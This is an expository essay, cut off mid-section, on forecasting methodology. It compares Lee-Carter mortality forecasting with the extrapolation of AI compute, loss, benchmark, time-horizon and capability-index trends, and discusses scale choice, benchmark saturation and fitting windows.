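# What mortality forecasting teaches about extrapolating AI compute, loss and benchmark trends

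## What the two fields forecast and how they extrapolate

Demographers and actuaries forecast mortality by estimating future death rates from past ones. The mortality rate is the number of deaths at a given age in a given year, divided by the population of that age exposed to the risk of dying. In rich countries these rates have fallen for more than a century, and most forecasts carry forward some version of the mortality improvement, which is the yearly percentage fall in a rate.

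AI trend forecasting is much younger than mortality forecasting. Forecasters measure the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (its compute), the model's average error in predicting text (its loss), or its scores on standard tests (benchmarks). They then extend the trend to later dates or larger models.

Forecasters in both fields usually transform the data until the points lie near a straight line, then extend the line. Demographers have had decades longer to learn how such extrapolations fail. No published study appears to compare the two fields at length, so the parallel between them is still untested, and it does not hold everywhere.

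### Who uses the forecasts

Pension funds and insurers that sell annuities promise to pay people an income until they die, without knowing when that will be. If 10,000 pensioners who each receive 20,000 dollars a year live one year longer than the fund forecast, the fund owes another 200 million dollars, ignoring interest. If they die sooner, the fund has collected more than it needed from workers and employers, who could have used the money for other things.

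Governments face the same problem for whole populations. Economic, social and health planning relies on population forecasts (Booth, Hyndman and colleagues, *Lee-Carter mortality forecasting*, 2006), and paying for the health care and social security of ageing populations has become a central concern across the developed world. The US Census Bureau has used the Lee-Carter model, the standard method in the field, as a benchmark for its population forecasts. *Understanding the Lee-Carter Mortality Forecasting Method* (Girosi and King, 2007) reports that two technical advisory panels for Social Security recommended the model or a method consistent with it.

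AI forecasts have a more varied group of users. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that both the large bets on AI infrastructure and the debate over AI policy depend on how fast AI progresses. They credit one chart, published by the Berkeley research non-profit METR, with helping to start advocacy for slowing AI development. Many leading developers have also committed to choosing safeguards according to measured capabilities, as Kwa, West and colleagues note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

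Other forecasters build on these trends. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say their original model used METR's measurements to predict when AI would become so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. They now see huge weaknesses in that method, including that nobody knows which measured value would correspond to that level of ability, and they prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up working engineers.

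If an AI forecast is too high, investors are left with idle data centres and governments with rules for dangers that have not arrived. If it is too low, safeguards come late. A pension fund can at least calculate afterwards how much money its forecasting error cost, but the harm from a late safeguard is harder to express in money.

### The Lee-Carter model

A table of death rates for a hundred ages over fifty years has 5,000 entries, and a forecaster who extended every age separately would have a hundred trends to defend. In 1992 Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter replaced them with one. Their model is

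log m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)k(t) + error(x,t)

where m(x,t) is the mortality rate at age x in year t and log is the natural logarithm, which turns equal percentage changes into equal steps. The term a(x) is the average of the log rate at age x over the fitting window, the span of past data that the forecaster uses. Across ages it traces the usual profile of mortality, high at birth, low in childhood and rising through adult life. The index k(t) is a single number for each year, common to all ages, and stands for the general level of mortality. The coefficient b(x) gives the strength with which the log rate at age x responds when the index moves. Whatever remains, such as an influenza season that killed unusually many old people, goes into the error.

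Suppose that a population has only two ages, 40 and 80, with these invented rates:

| Year | k(t) | Deaths per 1,000 at age 40 | Deaths per 1,000 at age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | +0.5 | 2.70 | 97.7 |
| 2010 | 0 | 2.00 | 80.0 |
| 2020 | −0.5 | 1.48 | 65.5 |
| 2030 (forecast) | −1.0 | 1.10 | 53.6 |

Between 2000 and 2020 the log rate fell by 0.6 at age 40 and by 0.4 at age 80. By convention the b(x) add up to 1, so b(40) is 0.6, b(80) is 0.4, and k(t) fell by 1.0. The averages a(40) and a(80) are the logs of 0.002 and 0.08. Since k(2000) is 0.5, the rate at age 40 in 2000 is 0.002 × e^(0.6 × 0.5), or 0.0027.

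The convention is needed because different parameter values can produce the same fitted rates. Since b(x) and k(t) enter the model only as a product, doubling every b(x) and halving every k(t) leaves the rates unchanged. So does adding a constant to every k(t) and adjusting a(x) to compensate. Lee and Carter make the b(x) sum to 1 over ages and the k(t) sum to 0 over years. Girosi and King instead make the squares of the b(x) sum to 1, which doesn't affect the forecasts.

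A forecaster estimates b(x) and k(t) from real data by singular value decomposition, a matrix technique that finds the pattern of this form that accounts for the most variation in the table. Lee and Carter then adjusted each year's k(t) until the model reproduced that year's total deaths, because fitting the logarithms of death rates gives too much weight to ages at which few people die.

How much of the variance a single index explains depends on the data. Girosi and King found that one component explained 93% of the variance for deaths from all causes among American men between 1950 and 2000, 38% for lung cancer among Swedish men, and 37% for homicide. They also proved that the forecast profile of rates across ages must eventually become jagged and unrealistic, because the rate at each age keeps changing at its own fixed speed. Even in the small example, the rate at 80 rises from 36 times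 the rate at 40 in 2000 to 49 times in 2030.

### Forecasting the index

Once the table has shrunk to one series, the forecast is short work. Lee and Carter treated the index as a random walk with drift:

k(t) = k(t−1) + d + e(t)

Each year's index value is the previous year's value plus a constant step d (the drift) and a random shock e(t) that is independent of earlier shocks. The best estimate of the drift is the last value of the index minus the first, divided by the number of years between them. In the example that is −1.0 divided by 20, or −0.05 a year, and ten more such steps take the index from −0.5 in 2020 to −1.0 in 2030. The death rate at age 40 then falls by about 3% a year (0.6 × 0.05) and the rate at 80 by about 2%. The central forecast is thus a straight line through the first and last values, and the values in between don't affect it. Lee and Carter allowed for other time-series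 models, but forecasters have used this one almost exclusively.

The forecast's uncertainty comes from the shocks. In a random walk, the index continues from wherever each shock leaves it, so the error after h years is the sum of h shocks. Its standard deviation is that of one shock multiplied by the square root of h. If yearly shocks in the example have a standard deviation of 0.04, the error after ten years has one of about 0.13. The index in 2030 then has a 95% probability of lying between −1.25 and −0.75, which puts the death rate at age 80 between 49 and 59 per 1,000.

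A range like this, meant to contain a future value with a stated probability, is called a prediction interval. Its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals, so if a forecaster's 95% intervals contain 70% of outcomes, they are too narrow. The interval above is also too narrow because it treats the drift of −0.05 as known exactly.

### Compute, loss and benchmark results

AI forecasters extrapolate three kinds of relationship, and a method that suits one may not suit another.

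Compute over calendar time is the AI series most like a mortality series. The forecaster plots the logarithm of compute against the date, and a straight line means growth by a constant factor each year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That figure counts all new capacity, however it is used. Training compute is a different series, and an older estimate cited by Kwa and colleagues had it doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Both series depend on what companies wanted and could afford to buy, and nobody can rerun those years under other conditions.

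Loss over compute is an experimental relationship. A developer trains a series of small models with one recipe (the same architecture, data and training method), fits a curve to their losses and reads off the loss of a larger model before paying for it. The usual curve is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = E + A/C^a

Here L(C) is the loss at compute C, E is the loss that would remain however large the model, and A and a are positive constants fitted to the small runs. The excess loss above E shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute. If a is 0.15, ten times the compute leaves 71% of the excess loss, and halving the excess takes about a hundred times the compute.

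The formula gives the loss expected from a given amount of compute, but it contains no date. Zhao and Ren stress in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) that the exponent holds only for the family of models and the range of sizes used in the fit. New data or a new training method can change both the floor and the slope. Developers change their recipes all the time, so a forecaster cannot get a dated forecast simply by feeding a compute trend into a loss curve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, with estimates ranging from no cut to fiftyfold depending on the model family used in the calculation.

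Benchmark results over release dates are what most people have in mind when they speak of AI progress. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues first timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took from a second or so to many hours. They then ran each AI on the same tasks, about eight times per task, and fitted

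P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the AI's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that passes through one half at z = 0. A task with t equal to h therefore has a 50% chance of success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, h came out at 59 minutes. At a required success rate of 80% the same model's horizon was only about 15 minutes.

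Kwa and colleagues then regressed the logarithm of the horizon on the release dates of 13 models from 2019 to 2025 and found a doubling every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. Their trend, if extended, reached a month of human work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. The pace has since risen. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. At that rate, the horizon would reach 167 hours in less than ten months, in about September 2027. The two forecasts use different tasks, but most of the gap between their dates comes from the difference in doubling times.

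Few of these forecasts have a stated range, but one by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, does. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% prediction interval from about 15 hours (20th percentile) to about 40 (80th percentile). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that by March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours and the forecast already looked much too conservative. Yet the November figure of 27 hours is well inside the range, if results from the two sets of tasks are comparable. The March measurement was too imprecise to judge the forecast by, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A single forecast cannot establish coverage, which requires many intervals with measurable outcomes.

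### The Epoch Capabilities Index in Lee-Carter form

Single benchmarks make poor time series. Within a year or two the best models score close to 100% and the line goes flat. The research organisation Epoch AI gets round this with a capability index, one score per AI model estimated jointly from many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues give the formula as

score(m,b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Model m's score on benchmark b depends on the model's capability C_m, the benchmark's difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. When the slope is steep, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

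Under the formula, a model with a capability C_m of 2 should score 88% on an easy benchmark with difficulty 1 and slope 2, and 18% on a hard one with difficulty 3 and slope 1.5. A successor with a C_m of 2.55 should score 96% and 34%. The same 0.55 increase in C_m therefore adds 8 points on the easy benchmark and 16 on the hard one.

Now undo the S-curve. The inverse of σ is the logit, log(s/(1 − s)), and applying it to the expected score gives

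logit score(m,b) = −α_b D_b + α_b C_m

This is the Lee-Carter equation with benchmarks in place of ages. The first term, −α_b D_b, is a constant for each benchmark, as a(x) is for each age. The slope α_b corresponds to b(x), and the model's capability C_m corresponds to k(t). The parameters are indeterminate in the same way, because a forecaster can stretch or shift the capability scale without changing any predicted score. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. The public version of the index instead fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI warns on its *Epoch Capabilities Index* page that only differences between scores are meaningful. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

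Both methods also leave time out of the first stage. Singular value decomposition does not depend on the order of the years, so shuffling the columns of the mortality table leaves each year's k(t) unchanged. The estimation of C_m does not use release dates either. In both fields, the trend appears only when the estimates are arranged by date.

| Mortality forecasting | AI forecasting | Where the match is loose |
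|---|---|---|
| Age x | Benchmark b | Ages are permanent; benchmarks saturate and others replace them |
| Year t | AI model m, placed by its release date | Several models may come out in a month, or none |
| Log mortality rate | Logit of the benchmark score | The two nearly agree for small values only |
| Average profile a(x) | −α_b D_b | An average in one case, a difficulty in the other |
| Response b(x) | Slope α_b | Little |
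| Index k(t) | Capability C_m | One value for a whole population against one per model |
| Drift d | Yearly gain in capability at the frontier | Two endpoints against a line through all the record-setting models |
| Life expectancy | Time horizon | The horizon depends on the choice of tasks |
| People born in the same years | Models of one generation or family | An analogy, with no shared formula |

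The two methods resemble each other more in their equations than in how they are fitted. A mortality table has a rate for every age in every year, whereas the data of Ho and colleagues contain 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The models can be placed on a common scale only because enough of them share enough benchmarks. Ho and colleagues minimise errors in the scores, not in the logits, and add a penalty that discourages extreme estimates. Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian model, mainly to better justify its uncertainty estimates (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

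The forecasting step differs too. Ho and colleagues use only the models that set a record on release. They find that capability rises by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) and extend the line to about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. When a model lands above an ordinary regression line like this one, the forecast is that progress will return to the line. In a random walk, the lead would be permanent, and the range of plausible futures would keep widening. A short series can hardly show which description fits AI better.

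A single index also misses some differences between AI models, as it misses part of the pattern in Swedish lung cancer. Ho and colleagues mention a separate analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, which distinguishes models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. This pattern is common in Anthropic's Claude models, which do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

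Larger differences limit how far lessons from one field apply to the other. AI forecasters have far fewer observations. Kwa and colleagues fitted their trend to 13 models over six years, while each of the ten countries that Booth and colleagues compared had reliable yearly rates from 1921 or earlier. AI developers can also run controlled experiments, changing one part of the training and repeating it, whereas demographers cannot rerun the twentieth century without smoking to see how mortality would have changed. Finally, capability has no natural unit comparable to a count of deaths, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies that any existing measure rises by equal amounts for equal improvements.

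Finally, AI can speed up its own development, whereas falling death rates do not speed up their own decline in any comparable way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that possibility. EconoTimes reported in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) that progress on Anthropic's benchmark index has been an estimated 1.9 times as fast since that month. METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

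## Choosing the quantity to extrapolate

A demographer can forecast life expectancy in 2040 by extending the trend in life expectancy itself, or by extending the trend in the death rate at every age and calculating life expectancy from the results. Both forecasts start from the same counts of deaths and people, but they seldom agree. AI forecasters face a similar choice when they decide whether to extrapolate benchmark scores, a capability index, time horizons or loss.

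### Life expectancy or death rates

The usual figure is period life expectancy, which is how long people would live on average if they faced one year's death rates at every age. Cohort life expectancy also includes the changes in death rates expected over a person's remaining life, so it is higher while mortality is falling. Bergeron-Boucher, Kjærgaard and colleagues (*The impact of the choice of life table statistics when forecasting mortality*, 2019) forecast mortality in 18 populations from five quantities, including death rates, the chance of surviving to each age, and life expectancy. They used the same data, from 1960 to 2014, and similar straight-line methods each time. By 2040 the forecasts for Danish men differed by 0.8 years of life expectancy, and those for Portuguese women by 6.1 years.

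Extrapolating death rates always produced a lower forecast of life expectancy than extrapolating life expectancy directly. For Japanese women, the death-rate method forecast a gain of 2.1 years between 2015 and 2025 and 1.9 years in the following decade, while the direct method forecast a gain of 3.0 years in each decade.

The gap arises because equal percentage falls in death rates don't always add equal amounts to life expectancy. Suppose that deaths in the first year of life fall from 100 per 1,000 births to 50, and then to 25. These steps are equal on a logarithmic scale, but if each infant saved lives another 70 years, the first adds 3.5 years to life expectancy and the second only 1.75. Once few people die young, further gains have to come from old age, where the death rate rises by roughly 10% with each year of age. A 2% fall in the rates then adds about a fifth of a year, because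 a person of 70 now faces the risk that a person of 69.8 faced a year earlier. A 1% fall adds half as much.

So if death rates at old ages keep falling at their past, slower pace, life expectancy rises ever more slowly. A forecaster who draws a straight line through life expectancy assumes, often without saying so, that improvement at old ages will speed up. *Literature Review of Long-Term Mortality Projections* says such forecasters also tend to predict faster gains because they rely more on international trends. That can't explain the gap in the 18 populations, where every forecast used only national data.

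Neither life expectancy nor death rates is always the better quantity to extrapolate. When Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues tested both on the years 1990 to 2014, the typical error for men was 0.92 years with life expectancy and 1.31 with death rates. For women, it was 0.67 years with life expectancy and 0.52 with death rates. Men's life expectancy was catching up with women's in those years, which favoured the more optimistic method, extrapolating life expectancy.

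In *A new method of projecting populations based on trends in life expectancy*, Mayhew and Smith (2013) reran the British government's 1981 projection for people over 50 in England and Wales. They extrapolated life expectancy at 50 and derived survival to later ages from it, whereas the government's actuaries had extrapolated death rates. Both methods predicted too few survivors. In 1992, men's survival to age 75 was 5% higher than Mayhew and Smith's method predicted and just over 10% higher than the official figure. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the quantity chosen, because Mayhew and Smith also fitted a curve that bends upwards, while the actuaries had assumed that male life expectancy at birth would rise only from 71 to 74 by 2040.

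### The fixed age pattern

The coefficients b(x) in the Lee-Carter model are fixed, so the ratio between any two ages' rates of mortality improvement stays constant throughout the forecast.

In the earlier example with two ages, the death rate falls by about 3% a year at 40 and by 2% at 80. Suppose that after 2020 these rates of decline are swapped, so that the death rate falls by 2% a year at 40 and by about 3% at 80. The sum of the two log rates still falls as much as the model predicts. But by 2030 the death rate at 80 is 48.5 per 1,000 instead of the forecast 53.6, and the rate at 40 is 1.21 per 1,000 instead of 1.10. The forecast is about 10% too high at 80 and about 10% too low at 40, but the errors do not cancel when counted in deaths, because it predicts about five too many deaths per 1,000 people aged 80 and about one too few per 10,000 people aged 40.

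Something like this happened in rich countries. *Extending the Lee-Carter Method to Model the Rotation of Age Patterns* (Li, Lee and Gerland, 2013) describes a decline in mortality that has slowed at young ages and accelerated at old ones, a change it calls rotation. A Lee-Carter model fitted to the earlier decades projects their slow improvement at old ages indefinitely.

*Stochastic frailty models for modeling and forecasting mortality* (Jarner, 2014) shows the effect on forecasts for American men aged 60. Jarner fitted the Lee-Carter model to four successive windows (1950–1980, 1960–1990, 1970–2000 and 1980–2010) and forecast the men's remaining life expectancy from each. Later windows gave higher forecasts because they contained more of the faster improvement, but all three forecasts that Jarner could compare with later data were too low. Moving the window forward helped, but even the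 latest data cannot include future improvement that is faster than any yet seen.

Over a longer horizon, the fixed pattern also produces implausible death rates among the young. Li and colleagues ran the model to 2098 for the 20 populations with the highest life expectancy. In five of them, including Spain and Finland, the projected death rate for infants fell below the rate for teenagers aged 15 to 19. In 2008 the infant rate was typically 11 times the teenage rate, and no population on record has had a lower death rate for infants than for teenagers.

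### Letting the pattern move

The obvious repair is to let b(x) change. Li and colleagues replace it with a weighted average of two patterns:

B(x,t) = (1 − w(t)) b₀(x) + w(t) bᵤ(x)

Here b₀(x) is the pattern estimated from past data, and bᵤ(x) is an ultimate pattern that is constant below age 65 and lower from then on. The weight w(t) starts to rise from 0 when life expectancy passes 80. Since the coefficients add up to 1, lowering them for children raises them for the old.

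The ultimate pattern is a judgement, based partly on evolutionary reasons for expecting infant mortality to stay above teenage mortality. Li and colleagues had tried for years to estimate the rotation from data but failed, partly because it differs between countries and periods. *Lifespan Disparity as an Additional Indicator for Evaluating Mortality Forecasts* points out that the rotated forecast keeps the life expectancy of the original Lee-Carter forecast and only redistributes the improvement among ages. If the original forecast of life expectancy is too low, the rotated one is too.

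Other repairs change the quantity being extrapolated. Bohk and Rau (2013), in *Probabilistic Mortality Forecasting with Varying Age-Specific Survival Improvements*, extrapolate the yearly rates of improvement instead of the death rates, so that a speed-up among the old can continue into the forecast. In tests on data for British and Danish women from 1991 to 2011, their model could produce smaller errors than Lee-Carter. For Denmark, where women's life expectancy had almost stalled in the 1980s, the model also used the trend of at least one other country, which the forecaster had to choose. Bongaarts (2005), in *Long-range trends in adult mortality*, found that the steepness of the adult mortality curve hardly changes over time, and built a projection method that shifts the curve.

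Jarner's repair starts from a possible cause. People differ in frailty, meaning their susceptibility to death, and the frail tend to die first. The survivors at 90 are therefore an unusually robust group. When mortality falls, more frail people reach 90, and their presence hides part of the improvement in each individual's risk. As fewer people die before 90, this offset shrinks and the observed improvement speeds up. In the model,

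m(x,t) = F(x,t) × exp(a(x) + b(x)k(t)), with F = 1/(1 + vI)

where F is the average frailty of those still alive, v is the variance of frailty at birth, and I is the risk that a person of average frailty has accumulated up to age x.

Jarner estimates v at 0.73. Suppose that I at age 90 starts at 3, and that individual risks at every age then halve three times. Each halving raises F, so the observed death rate at 90 falls by less than half, first by 24%, then by 32% and then by 39%. The observed improvement accelerates even though individual risks fall by the same proportion each time.

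Adding frailty raised the forecasts for American men, but all those that could be compared with later data were still too low. Jarner concludes that frailty can be at most a contributing factor. The models with and without frailty also fit the past almost equally well, so a forecaster could not have chosen between them by fit alone. Jarner had to choose v by how well the model, fitted to 1970–2000, forecast the deaths of 2001–2010.

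### Benchmarks that fill up

Once the leading AIs answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, further progress shows up only on harder tests, much as gains in survival moved from infants to the old. The table uses the formula behind Epoch's capability index to show how this affects a forecast based on a fixed set of tests. It takes the easy and hard benchmarks from the earlier example and raises capability by 0.55 each time.

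| Capability | Easy benchmark (%) | Hard benchmark (%) | Average (%) | Gain in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 88.1 | 18.2 | 53.2 | |
| 2.55 | 95.7 | 33.7 | 64.7 | 11.6 |
| 3.10 | 98.5 | 53.7 | 76.1 | 11.4 |
| 3.65 | 99.5 | 72.6 | 86.1 | 9.9 |
| 4.20 | 99.8 | 85.8 | 92.8 | 6.8 |

Anyone who extrapolated the average would report a slowdown, even though capability rises steadily by construction. Converting scores to logits removes the bend in theory, but the difference between 99.5% and 99.8% may depend on a handful of questions, some with wrong answer keys.

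AI researchers keep adding harder tests, and METR has had to revise its task suite too. Demographers don't face this problem, because age 80 means the same thing in every year's data. A capability index can put old and new tests on one scale, but the new tests may distort its trend. Lewis notes that Epoch's index began to rise faster in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning arrived at about the same time. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier ones. If researchers build tests around whatever the newest AIs do best, the index will rise faster than one based on a balanced set of tests.

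Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and the reasoning models may have just improved faster. Even so, the lesson from mortality applies only in part. A fixed age pattern made forecasts of old-age survival too low, and a fixed set of tests will likewise understate later progress, but a set that researchers keep renewing can overstate it.

### What a tenfold longer time horizon is worth

Time horizons seem to avoid the problem because their unit, an hour of skilled human work, has a meaning outside any test. METR's formula assumes, however, that each doubling of the human time for a task makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian checked this on METR's data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces:

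log-odds of success = α − β f(log t)

where α is the ability of the AI, t is the human time for the task, β is a positive constant and f is the spline, which is the same for all the AIs. The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. For an AI, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes 3.

In a range where tasks that take humans longer are barely harder, a small gain in ability greatly lengthens an AI's time horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of human time adds 0.2 units of difficulty up to 30 minutes and 1 unit after that. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes 3.3 doublings, so the AI's ability must rise by about 0.7 units. Extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours also takes 3.3 doublings but requires a gain of 3.3 units. The two steps look identical on METR's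 chart, although the second requires five times the improvement.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The curves beat the straight line on all twelve accuracy measures, largely because they gave better estimates for AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

Nguyen and Fithian still accept the exponential growth of time horizons as an empirical finding. Their models don't use release dates. When they plotted their estimates of ability (α) instead of horizons and rescaled them, the points fell almost exactly on METR's original ones. METR's chart may therefore show the trend in ability correctly even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

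The labels matter more for forecasts. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising with human time at the same rate beyond that. If difficulty levels off again between 30 and 167 hours, AIs will get through that range faster than the present trend implies, and if it rises more steeply, they will take longer.

### Does capability have a scale?

Lewis objects that no measure of AI capability, including time horizons, rises by equal amounts for equal improvements. Without a measure that does, called an interval scale, a forecaster cannot say that AI progress is accelerating or that one release was a bigger advance than another.

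Epoch's index assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-curve of the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the data would only be enough to rank the AIs, not to measure how far apart they are. Even with it, the index measures how well AIs answer benchmark questions, which need not rise in proportion to anything else that people mean by capability.

Lewis compares two ways of plotting the same time-horizon results. On METR's suite, each 6-percentage-point increase in the share of tasks completed goes with roughly one doubling of the horizon, so the share rises steadily while the horizon grows exponentially. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability, that one update would have been a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic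 scale, it was about 1.3 doublings. We can't tell from the data which description is right.

Demographers have no single correct scale for measuring progress either. Cutting infant deaths from 100 to 50 per 1,000 births is the same improvement in log rates as cutting them from 2 to 1, but it saves far more years of life. A pension fund needs to know how many of its members will be alive in 2040, which can be checked by counting them then, so it doesn't have to decide which improvement was greater.

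An AI forecaster can likewise predict something observable, such as the date when an AI first completes half of a named set of 100-hour tasks. Relabelling the capability axis cannot change that date. Lewis similarly advises arguing about concrete indicators where possible, and using economic ones as the least bad summary for general questions.

I find this reply convincing as a defence of forecasting, but it leaves the forecaster with a choice of scale all the same.

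A straight line on one scale is a curve on another, so the choice of scale still changes the predicted date. Only past forecasts can show which scale extrapolates better, and in the 18 populations the better scale differed between men and women. An observable result may also be only distantly related to what people want to know. Lifland and colleagues now see this as one weakness of forecasts based on time horizons.

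### From loss to benchmark score

Loss is observable too, but people outside a laboratory mostly want to know what a model will be able to do, so the developer has to convert a forecast of loss into a forecast of benchmark scores.

Benchmark scores are hard to predict from loss partly because loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a benchmark draws on a small part of it. A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting recipes and football reports without improving at algebra. Two models trained on different mixtures of text can have the same loss and very different scores in mathematics. Developers also train models further after the text-prediction stage, for example by rewarding correct solutions, and this can raise scores with no matching fall in loss.

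The way tests are scored also makes forecasting harder. Suppose that a problem takes 20 steps, that an error in any step spoils the answer, and that errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves fewer than one problem in a thousand. At 90% per step it solves 12% of them, at 95% it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. A developer whose small models all score close to zero has almost no data for estimating the later rise. Small errors in the per-step forecast also become larger errors in the predicted score. If the forecast is 95% per step and the true rate is 97%, the predicted score is 36% instead of 54%.

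Lourie, Hu and Cho examined published results of this kind in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They found that benchmark performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

The corresponding conversion in mortality forecasting is much more dependable. Mayhew and Smith had to convert a forecast of life expectancy at 50 into the ages to which given percentages of men would survive. For every percentage they report, from 1% to 99%, a straight line relating the two accounted for at least 96% of the variation. This close relationship is unsurprising, because life expectancy and survival are both calculated from the same deaths. No such arithmetic connects loss to benchmark scores. A developer who promises a score therefore has to test the whole forecast, from the small training runs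 to the larger model's benchmark results, because a good record of forecasting loss covers only the first step.

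## Choosing the years to fit and handling breaks in the trend

After choosing a quantity, forecasters must decide which years of its history to fit. A straight-line forecast continues the average slope over those years, so changing the first year can change the forecast a lot.

Suppose a mortality index fell by 0.03 a year from 1950 to 1975 and by 0.06 a year from 1975 to 1985. A fitting window starting in 1950 gives a drift of about −0.039 a year, and one starting in 1975 gives −0.06. For the 80-year-olds in the earlier example, whose log death rate moves by 0.4 for each unit of the index, the death rate is forecast to fall between 1985 and 2000 by 21% with the long window and 30% with the short one.

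The short window is better if the faster decline continues, but it contains only ten yearly changes instead of 35. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.04, the estimated drift has a standard error of about 0.007 with the long window and 0.013 with the short one. Forecasters therefore have to weigh the risk of using outdated years against the risk of mistaking a few unusual years for a trend.

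### Two rules for the first year

Lee and Carter used American data from 1900 to 1989. Lee and Miller re-examined the method in 2001 and found that forecasts based on those years were biased for 1990 to 1997. They also found that the age pattern of improvement was different before and after 1950, and a fixed b(x) cannot represent that difference. Their rule, as Booth and colleagues describe it, is to start in 1950. The rule is easy to apply and the same for every country, but it doesn't handle breaks after 1950.

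Booth, Maindonald and Smith use the data to choose which years to fit. In 2002 they found that Australian mortality had not fallen at a constant rate between 1907 and 1999. Their method keeps the last year of the window fixed and tries every possible start year. For each start year, they fit the Lee-Carter model twice, once with the index free to move and once with it on a straight line, and compare how badly the two versions fit the deaths. They choose the start year at which the straight-line version's disadvantage becomes much smaller than it was for earlier start years.

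For windows ending in 1985, this rule picked first years between 1962 (Switzerland) and 1976 (Swedish men and Canadian women). The shortest windows therefore cover only ten years. A gentle curve looks nearly straight over such a short period, so a good linear fit from 1976 to 1985 is weak evidence that the linear trend will continue.

### The starting value

A forecast can also go wrong in its first year. The Lee-Carter model has only one index for all ages, so its fitted rates for the last year of data differ somewhat from the actual rates. A forecast that starts from the fitted rates carries this difference forward, which demographers call jump-off error. In Lee and Miller's American test, this error came to 0.6 years of life expectancy and was the main source of error.

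Lee and Miller's remedy was to start the forecast from the actual death rates in the last year of data. If that year had a bad influenza winter, the whole forecast starts from unusually high rates, so some demographers average the last two or three years instead.

Booth and colleagues tested windows and starting values separately. They fitted the model to data up to 1985 for men and women in ten countries and forecast 1986 to 2000. The table gives the average absolute errors for the versions that, like Lee and Carter's, adjust the index to match total deaths.

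| First year of the window | Log death rates, fitted start | Log death rates, actual start | Life expectancy in years, fitted start | Life expectancy in years, actual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 or 1921 | 0.384 | 0.184 | 0.775 | 0.718 |
| 1950 | 0.187 | 0.171 | 0.850 | 0.756 |
| Chosen by fit (1962 to 1976) | 0.171 | 0.172 | 0.535 | 0.498 |

For death rates, starting the forecast from the actual values removes most of the disadvantage of fitting to a long window. For life expectancy, the starting value matters less, and only windows chosen by fit do clearly better than the whole century. A window that begins in 1950 does slightly worse.

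A method's accuracy can depend heavily on the population. In Sweden, Lee and Miller's version cut the original method's average error in life expectancy from 0.65 years to 0.16 for women, but raised it from 0.79 to 1.24 for men. With fitting periods chosen by goodness of fit, the errors were 0.17 for women and 0.61 for men. *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?* (Lutz and Goldstein, 2004) includes a study by Hans Lundström and Jan Qvist that applies the Lee-Carter model to trend shifts in Swedish mortality.

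The evidence for short windows is only moderate. When Booth and colleagues compared complete methods, they found no statistically significant difference in accuracy for life expectancy. They also warn that the pattern may differ in forecasts longer than 15 years. An error in the starting value matters less as the forecast goes on, but an error in the slope builds up every year, so a slope fitted to ten years of data is a fragile basis for a fifty-year forecast.

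### Slopes, levels and shocks

A forecaster can exclude old breaks in the trend by starting the fit in a later year. When something unusual appears in the latest data, the forecaster has to decide what kind of change it is.

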